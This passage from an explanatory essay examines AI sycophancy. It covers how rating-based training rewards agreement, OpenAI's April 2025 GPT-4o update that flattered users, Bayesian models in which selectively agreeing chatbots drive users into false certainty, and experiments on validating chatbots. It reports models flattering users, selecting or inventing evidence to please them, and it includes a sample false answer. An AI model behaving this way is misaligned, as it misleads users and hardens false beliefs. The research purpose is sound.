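> There is evidence that it does. One study of the United States between 1960 and 2000 found that when immigrants' share of a skill group rose by one percentage point, native workers' wages in that group fell by about 0.75 percent. Low-skilled immigrants compete most directly with low-skilled natives. Studies with stronger causal methods also tend to find more negative effects on wages.

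And a false one might read:

> Yes. Economists have established that immigration drives down native workers' wages, and the studies that deny it come from people who profit from cheap labour.

The figures in the full answer come largely from *Does Immigration Affect Native Wages?*, in which Nedoncelle, Marchal and colleagues (2025) review 2,992 estimates from 88 studies. They describe the average effect as centred on zero, with large differences between studies that chance cannot explain. They counted 1,623 negative estimates and 1,089 positive ones, so an assistant could write pages of accurate citations supporting either neighbour.

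The selective answer is accurate too. Its main figure appears in *Do immigrant workers depress the wages of native workers?*, economist Giovanni Peri's review for IZA World of Labor of 27 studies published up to 2013. But Peri identifies this figure as the largest loss in any of the studies. It also measures competition within one skill group and leaves out ways immigration can raise demand for other workers and lead firms to invest. Peri's average is almost exactly zero, slightly more favourable to immigration than the newer review's. An assistant eager to please the second neighbour could cite Peri alone and omit the later evidence.

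If the second neighbour asks instead, the full answer should keep its figures and change only its closing advice. It might say that the wage evidence gives little reason to oppose higher immigration but some reason to watch the effect on earlier immigrants. The false answer fails the test immediately, because no assistant would tell the second neighbour that economists had settled the matter the other way around. Its attack on researchers' motives would also help to build an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. The selective answer passes a check of its individual claims and fails only when someone asks what it left out.

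### Why training pulls toward agreement

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed ratings that Anthropic had used to train its models. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

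Shapira and colleagues worked out when agreement wins. In an idealized version of training, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

*p*<sub>tuned</sub>(answer | question) ∝ *p*<sub>original</sub>(answer | question) × *e*<sup>*k* · *r*(question, answer)</sup>

Here *r* is the reward and *k* is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting one. With *k* = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7, and the rate rises to about 54%. If correcting answers earned the extra point, the rate would fall. Ratings have the most influence when the original model gives a mix of both kinds of answer, and little when it nearly always gives the same kind.

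To see how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on a substantial minority of the questions, roughly 30% to 40%, but correction did on most. Tolety and colleagues argue that naive personalization will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

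Contested questions may be more vulnerable to sycophancy than factual ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weak overall preference for validating answers, but it was larger for contested moral and interpersonal claims in all three of their datasets. For these claims, the gap in favour of validation was 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 14.7 in Anthropic's data. It was only 3.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. Much of the preference may therefore depend on how developers collect ratings.

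Recruiting raters from both sides of politics would not necessarily remove sycophancy. If left-wing and right-wing raters each reward answers that agree with the person asking, the model can learn to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they then reward their own beliefs. They did not test this, but when a model is tuned on one user's ratings, that user is rating answers to their own prompts.

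AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to follow such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often.

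### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

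OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory sometimes made the problem worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

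Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

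This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. Training had pushed the model to seek users' approval. Users had not asked for a model with their values, so the episode was not a failure of stance setting and is a poor argument against letting people choose values. It is a good reason not to treat their approval as proof that an answer served them well.

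### Can facts and values be separated?

The four-part division assumes that an assistant can hold the facts fixed while the values change. A critic can reply that on contested questions the facts can't be cleanly separated from the values. To ask about "the effect on wages", someone must first decide whose wages count, over what period and compared with what. Methods involve similar choices. Nedoncelle and colleagues found that studies comparing whole regions produce smaller and more positive estimates than studies comparing skill groups across a country, partly because the regional studies capture gains that spread between groups. How much evidence a person requires before calling a small loss real may also depend on whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed harm. On this view, there is no value-free set of facts to hold fixed, and an assistant that claims to have one is presenting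 its developer's values as facts.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and five research design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

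The link to ideology is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates that contradicted the link, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once they correct the error. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions. Neither side disputes that the estimates varied widely, which is enough to show that the same data can yield different findings when different researchers analyze it.

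This objection is weaker against the invariance test than against the idea of a neutral answer, because the test requires only that an assistant treat its users alike. In the equation behind the Pander Score, *a* is the model's starting point on each proposition and includes any constant slant, while *b* measures only the model's movement toward the user. If an assistant's account of wages leaned left for both neighbours, that bias would be worth correcting and would add to the risk of homogenization, but it would not be sycophancy.

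Entanglement also leaves many conditional claims unaffected. An assistant can tell both neighbours, with equal confidence, that regional comparisons tend to give one result and comparisons of skill groups another. The neighbours' values may affect which comparison they care about, but not the results. When an assistant has used a person's values to narrow the question, for instance to low-paid workers born in the country, it can say so and mention that a different choice would give a different answer.

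The reply is weaker for words that both describe and judge. If a user asks whether employers exploit immigrant workers, no single probability will suit everyone, because people who agree on all the details may still disagree about what counts as exploitation. The assistant can give every user the same account of pay, hours and legal status, but whether "exploitation" fits depends partly on the user's values.

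## Why agreement can raise confidence even in a careful reasoner

One-sided answers matter to the objection only if they change what people believe. The obvious reasons they might are people's laziness and vanity, but agreement can also mislead someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly if they are wrong about how the evidence was chosen.

### Weighing evidence in odds

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayesian updating, which is easiest to follow in odds. If someone gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. New evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

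new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | claim true) / *P*(evidence | claim false)

Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

Suppose the two neighbours disagree about the factual claim that immigration has lowered the pay of low-paid workers in their country. The first gives it a 60% chance of being true and the second gives it 40%. Each asks an assistant and receives three points that support their own view, and treats each point as twice as likely to turn up if that view is correct. The first neighbour's odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, a probability of about 92%. The second neighbour's odds against the claim also rise from 1.5 to 12, so the second now gives the claim a probability of about 8%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 85, though neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

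The neighbours misjudge how the points were chosen. If the assistant picks points because they agree with the user, and could have found three whether or not the claim was true, then the user is equally likely to hear them either way. The ratio is 1, and the neighbours should stay at 60% and 40%. On a contested question an assistant can nearly always find three points, as the thousands of conflicting wage estimates in the previous section suggest. The quality of the points can still be informative, because getting a weak argument after asking for the best case for a view can be a reason to doubt that view.

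### A source that draws on the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, turn this into a general model. A user has some initial evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with an example. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its example from the world:

example ~ *p*(example | how the world really is)

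A sycophantic chatbot draws an example that would be typical if the user were right:

example ~ *p*(example | user's hypothesis)

The user can't tell the unbiased source from the sycophantic one and updates in the same way on both. Examples from the unbiased source gradually favour whichever hypothesis best predicts the real world, so the user approaches the truth. The sycophantic source instead gives examples that favour the hypothesis the user happened to mention, and the user grows more certain of it without gaining any real evidence.

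Suppose 100 people, like the first neighbour, think the wage claim is 60% likely to be true. In the model, people voice a view with a probability equal to their belief in it, so about 60 tell the chatbot the claim is true and 40 say it is false. After enough examples, about 60 become almost certain it is true and about 40 almost certain it is false. The split would be the same whether or not immigration had lowered anyone's pay. Batista and Griffiths say such a population makes no progress, in the sense that its average belief is still 60%. An unbiased source would have brought nearly all 100 close to the right answer.

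The user in this model has no desire to be proved right and does not avoid unwelcome facts. The chatbot need not say anything false either, since it can give real examples that happen to fit the user's belief.

### What the user knows about the slant

In the model, letting users set the assistant's stance has an advantage over inferred personalization. A neighbour who asked for the case for less immigration can treat three agreeing points as one-sided advocacy. If the assistant inferred that preference without being told, the neighbour may reasonably take the same points for a fair sample of the arguments.

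A careful user can discount only the agreement they know they asked for. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, statements about guns and abortion also changed ChatGPT's answers about the economy, and a user would have no reason to discount those answers.

A user who only suspects a slant has a harder calculation. Suppose a randomly chosen point would support the first neighbour's view two thirds of the time if that view were right and one third of the time if it were wrong. If the assistant picks an agreeing point half the time and a random one otherwise, each agreeing point should multiply the odds by 1.25 instead of 2. Three of them would raise the neighbour's confidence from 60% to about 75%. The right discount depends on how often the assistant selects for agreement, which few users could know. If the slant is as slight as the Princeton audit found, dismissing every agreeable answer would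 also be a mistake, because it would discard good evidence.

### Whether people allow for what they don't see

Knowing that a source is selective helps only if people act on that knowledge. Economists call the failure to do so selection neglect. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for it in an experiment where participants knew how their information was selected. They had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin, and accurate estimates could earn them money.

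Correcting for the selection was fairly easy. After a guess of "above 100", any hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so a participant could count it as 70, the average of the three. In one round, people who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but the correct estimate was 110. Participants gave 119 on average, while a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number gave 110.

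The average mixes two kinds of people. Among the roughly half of participants who followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't reduce the neglect. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut it by about half, which suggests that many participants could make the correction but hadn't thought of it.

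Arguments produce the same error as numbers. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), students read about legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, though the instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read one side were also more confident than students who read both, giving narrower ranges around their predictions.

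The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, as is generally true of contested questions. It shrank when students first had to rate how strong the missing side's arguments would be, with the gap between the two groups' predictions falling from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students never saw the opposing arguments, so an assistant might reduce the bias just by asking its user how strong the other side's case is likely to be.

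Warnings about AI have had mixed results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right. The estimates were slightly in the hoped-for direction, so a small benefit remains possible. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning about selective information roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political attitudes. That chatbot, however, mostly argued against what people already thought. People may find it easier to discount a slanted source when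 they dislike its conclusion, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but many people think of something like "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their current guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence.

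The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers gave it different instructions for five groups.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
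| Ran the game with no further instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from the confirming chatbot and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. The second sequence rules out that guess but still fits another wrong one, "even numbers in ascending order". This may be why random sequences, which rule out many wrong guesses at once, worked better than sequences aimed at a single guess.

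Confidence fell in the groups where more people discovered the rule. Between the first and last rounds, it dropped by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences, but rose by 9.5 with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the uninstructed one. Since most people in every group were wrong, a fall was usually appropriate. Participants who talked to the uninstructed chatbot became surer of their answers although about 94% had failed to find the rule.

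The contrast between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot is large and clear, but other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be due to chance, and the one between the disconfirming and uninstructed chatbots only just passed the researchers' planned test. Also, about 16% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. If the most frustrated people dropped out, the confidence figures could be somewhat off.

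It is also uncertain whether the uninstructed chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request to check that guess, and so offered examples that fit. The effect on the user is the same, but the remedy might differ, because training a model to flatter less would not necessarily teach it to pick more informative examples. Participants also had no stake in a rule about even numbers. They would have held a belief about immigration for longer, which could make it harder to change or make agreement more welcome.

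### A model of spiralling into false belief

The puzzle lasted three rounds, but some people talk to chatbots for weeks. Journalists and support groups have described users who became certain of outlandish things after long conversations, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) to test whether sycophancy could do this even to a user who updates their beliefs perfectly.

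The user is unsure about a fact with two possible answers, for instance whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each of 100 rounds goes as follows:

1. The user voices one of the two answers, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
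3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and says whatever will most strengthen the view the user just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two at random, truthfully.
4. The user updates as if the chatbot were always impartial.

If the user voices a doubt about vaccines, the chatbot's two pieces of evidence might be a study that finds no link to autism and a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either, while a sycophantic one mentions the reaction or falsely reports that the study found a link.

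Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were. In that last case, the conversation contains no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever answer the early rounds happened to favour.

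The first remedy they tested prevents the chatbot from saying anything false but still lets it choose which truth to report. This made spirals rarer, but sycophancy still raised their rate. Even when the user is wrong, at least one of the two pieces of evidence the chatbot can choose from will support them 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. With ten pieces, the figure would be over 99%. Requiring every statement to be accurate therefore protects users least on questions with abundant evidence on both sides.

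The second remedy is to warn the user, who then tries to work out from the replies both the answer and how sycophantic the chatbot is. This helped much more. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) later simulated the same model and found that, when sycophancy was high, roughly 45% of unwarned users became falsely certain, compared with almost no warned users. Chandra and colleagues found that warned users were still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Higher rates did warned users less harm because they noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot.

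Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that could invent evidence, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

The simulations show only that the spiral becomes more likely, although *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes it as "structurally guaranteed". The unwarned user calculates perfectly but starts with complete faith in the chatbot's impartiality and keeps it through 100 rounds, however often the chatbot agrees with them. If a warned user starts at 50% and is right about how the chatbot works and how common each degree of sycophancy is, probability theory implies that their average chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer can't exceed about 1 in 99. That risk is small for one person but could still affect many people on a service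 with hundreds of millions of users.

### What the models leave out

Both models concern questions that have a true answer. The question of whether a country should admit more immigrants may not have a true answer in the same sense, so the models apply more directly to the factual beliefs that support a political position than to the position itself.

They also make the assistant the user's only source. Suppose that, in Chandra and colleagues' set-up, a user keeps voicing the false answer to a chatbot that always picks whichever truth the user would most welcome. As calculated above, 64% of its reports will support the false answer, compared with 40% from an impartial source. The user's belief will drift toward the false answer only if more than half of what they hear supports it, so the chatbot would have to supply at least about 42% of their evidence. Many people who also read the news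 and talk to colleagues would get less than that from a chatbot. This assumes they give those other sources as much weight as the chatbot, which someone in an echo chamber would not.

Each simulated reply contains a single point, but a real answer that sides with the user may also include qualifications and facts the user hadn't considered. This information can outweigh the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together on average.

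Finally, the simulated users state a view and accept the reply without arguing. Even the participants in the rule-discovery experiment couldn't test a guess by proposing their own sequence. A real user can ask for a source, point out a gap or request the strongest case against their own position. An assistant that tends to please its users would probably grant that last request, so its compliance could help a curious user even though it misleads an incurious one.

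## What experiments find when people talk to agreeing assistants

Models of careful reasoners can show how agreement might strengthen a belief, but testing whether it does requires experiments with people. Since 2025, several research teams have had thousands of people talk to chatbots that agreed with them, and the main results seem to conflict. Two large studies found that agreeing chatbots made people more certain they were right, while a third found that talking to one brought people's choices closer together. Much of this disagreement arises because the teams compared the agreeing chatbot with different things.

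Belief reinforcement can make people's views more extreme or make people more certain of them, and the experiments don't always find both. For example, someone who wants slightly less immigration becomes more extreme if they come to want none, and more certain if they still want slightly less but no longer have any doubts about it.

### Agreement compared with disagreement

The most direct evidence on politics comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants talked briefly with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further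 above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Rathje and colleagues then separated the effects of an agreeable chatbot's facts from those of its validation of the user. One-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the conversation. This suggests that a chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still presented one-sided facts would be less pleasant but would still harden opinions. This matters for stance setting because an assistant that argues from a user's chosen standpoint doesn't need to flatter the user but will probably select facts that support that standpoint.

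Participants also judged bias by whether the chatbot agreed with them. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had given both a slant.

An earlier experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), looked at what people ask rather than what they believe. Participants asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a conversational AI than with an ordinary search engine, and an AI that shared their opinion strengthened this tendency. A user's questions can therefore add to any slant already in the answers.

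Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts instead of politics. They first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than humans. The 49 appears to be an average of three results in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The first is a 48-point gap on general requests for advice. In the counts from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, humans approved in 39% of the answers that took a clear side and the models in about 87%, on average, which is more than twice as often. The other two results are the models' approval rates in cases where Reddit readers had judged the user to be in the wrong (51%) and in cases where the user described something harmful, dishonest or illegal (47%).

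For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates also exclude answers that took no clear side, which were most of the answers. With those answers included, humans explicitly approved in about 12% of their replies to the advice requests and GPT-4o in about 19%. The models still lean toward approval, but an ordinary user would see explicit approval less often than the headline rates suggest.

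Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one dilemma, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the third experiment, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences between participants who received agreement and those who received disapproval, in points on seven-point scales. "Willingness to repair" combines apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

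| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew the facts and had formed a view. Neither a warm tone nor labeling the reply as written by an AI made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People did trust a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

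These differences are large, but they do not show how much agreement changes people on its own. In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The gap between the two groups therefore has two parts:

gap = (agreement − no chatbot) + (no chatbot − disapproval)

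The 1.04-point gap could come from agreement making people feel more in the right, from disapproval making them feel less so, or from both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, but say that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their agreeing chatbot was fairly realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The disapproving chatbot was less realistic, since few people use an assistant that condemns whatever they have done.

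### Agreement compared with a neutral assistant, or with none

The effect on certainty shrinks or disappears when researchers use a milder comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one.

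In a separate experiment by the same team with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. The team also found that three weeks of sycophancy did not lead people to rate themselves further above the average person, an effect Rathje and colleagues had found after brief chats. The studies differ in topic and in how strongly the chatbots agreed, so the choice of comparison group may not fully explain the different results.

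Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and that only versions made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes changed them. This is an important qualification because most people talk to standard models.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment covers the broadest range of decisions and includes decisions made without a chatbot for comparison. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide money between savings and an investment fund, and how much prize money to move from the winner of a contest to the loser. Many of the decisions had real money at stake.

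Participants read about each decision, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot. Some chatbots were ordinary, and others had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Participants opened the chat with an editable, ready-made message that included their leaning. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

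The main measure compares people who started out leaning in opposite directions:

change in polarization = (change among people leaning up) − (change among people leaning down)

Here "up" means the larger amount or the more favourable option, such as giving the stranger more. A positive result means the chatbot pushed the two groups apart, and a negative one means it brought them together. The changes in the table are in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely choices varied among people who had no chat.

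| | Ordinary chatbot | Encouraging chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Change among people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in polarization | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions. Yet people moved away from their initial leaning. Without a chat, the two groups' choices ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth.

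The encouraging chatbot removed nearly all of the moderating effect but did not polarize people. Its estimated effect was −0.033, with a margin of error from about −0.10 to +0.04, so it can't be distinguished from zero. A small polarizing effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely for decisions of this kind.

The size of the moderating effect depends partly on three decisions that offered only two options. Someone who already leans toward "yes" can't choose a stronger answer, so a chat that made people's answers more random would look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these three choices with a measure of how sure people were, the reduction in polarization fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced polarization in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the effect was statistically detectable in only ten. In one decision, about how much to pay for coffee,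 it seems to have increased polarization.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize people's choices. Only six experts correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

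### Why an agreeing chatbot can moderate people

An assistant can favour a user's side and still tell the user something new. In one conversation, a participant was deciding how many dull counting jobs to do for pay and leaned toward doing more. The chatbot replied that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. The participant had probably thought of the money already, so the warning may have been the more useful part of the answer.

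Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened often. People who lean one way have usually overlooked some reasons to go the other way, so an opposing point can influence them more than another supporting one. The ordinary chatbot in this experiment devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side. In Batista and Griffiths's Bayesian account, by contrast, a sycophantic reply contains only an example that fits the user's guess.

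Several results support this explanation. In decisions with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. The balance of arguments was also a better predictor of how far people moved than agreement or flattery, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

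Other explanations fit the results less well. The encouraging chatbot moderated people less, when it should have moderated them more if obvious flattery had made them suspicious and led them to reconsider. People did not moderate more in decisions they spent longer on, which counts against extra time to think as the explanation. Their answers also became more accurate, which would not have happened if they were answering at random.

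This means a mild slant might not harden the neighbours' views at all. Suppose an ordinary assistant gives the first neighbour five reasons for less immigration and three against. If the five are familiar and the three are new, the neighbour may end up less opposed to immigration than before. But if the neighbour has told the assistant to argue only for less immigration, the three opposing reasons might never appear. Even with the encouraging chatbot, which did not polarize people, 23% of the arguments supported the other side.

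Assistants now on the market are closer to the ordinary chatbot than to the encouraging one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about two thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the encouraging one. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward greater sycophancy. These results are weak evidence about assistants whose stance the user has chosen, because the messages revealed the user's leaning without asking the model to share it.

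### Certainty, and the missing political questions

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured choices, but people can choose more moderately while becoming more certain. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that they had made the right decision, but not detectably more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured.

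The encouraging chatbot is more worrying because it raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but appeared to improve their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant. It hardly changed people's choices, so anyone who looked only at those would miss its effect on confidence.

Few of the 30 decisions are political. One is about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and others involve carbon emissions and the fairness of dividing a prize. None concerns abortion, gun rights or immigration. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, which is weak evidence against this, but deciding whether to give $3 to a stranger is very different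 from taking a side in a partisan dispute.

Politics could differ because people who follow it have often heard the main opposing arguments, so a chatbot that mentions them would add less than it does in an unfamiliar economic game. Participants who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions moderated more than the others, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.19. This is what one would expect if new information caused the moderation, but the difference could be due to chance. People who are familiar with a political dispute also may not know the evidence. Few voters, for example, could say what economists have found about immigration and wages.

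The experimental results are more consistent for extra sycophancy than for ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a chatbot agree more with users made their choices less moderate, and Rathje and colleagues found that explicitly sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. Whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people more or less extreme than no chatbot probably depends on how much new information it gives them. On political questions, where standard models seem to have had no effect, the new information and the chatbot's slant toward the user's view may roughly cancel out. This is a guess, but it fits both sets of results.

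### What people want from an assistant

An assistant that always takes people's side can do more harm if they like using it, and experiments suggest that they do. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated the agreeing chatbot's answers higher than the disapproving one's, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

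But people can prefer agreement to disapproval without wanting as much agreement as possible. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short, unlabelled conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

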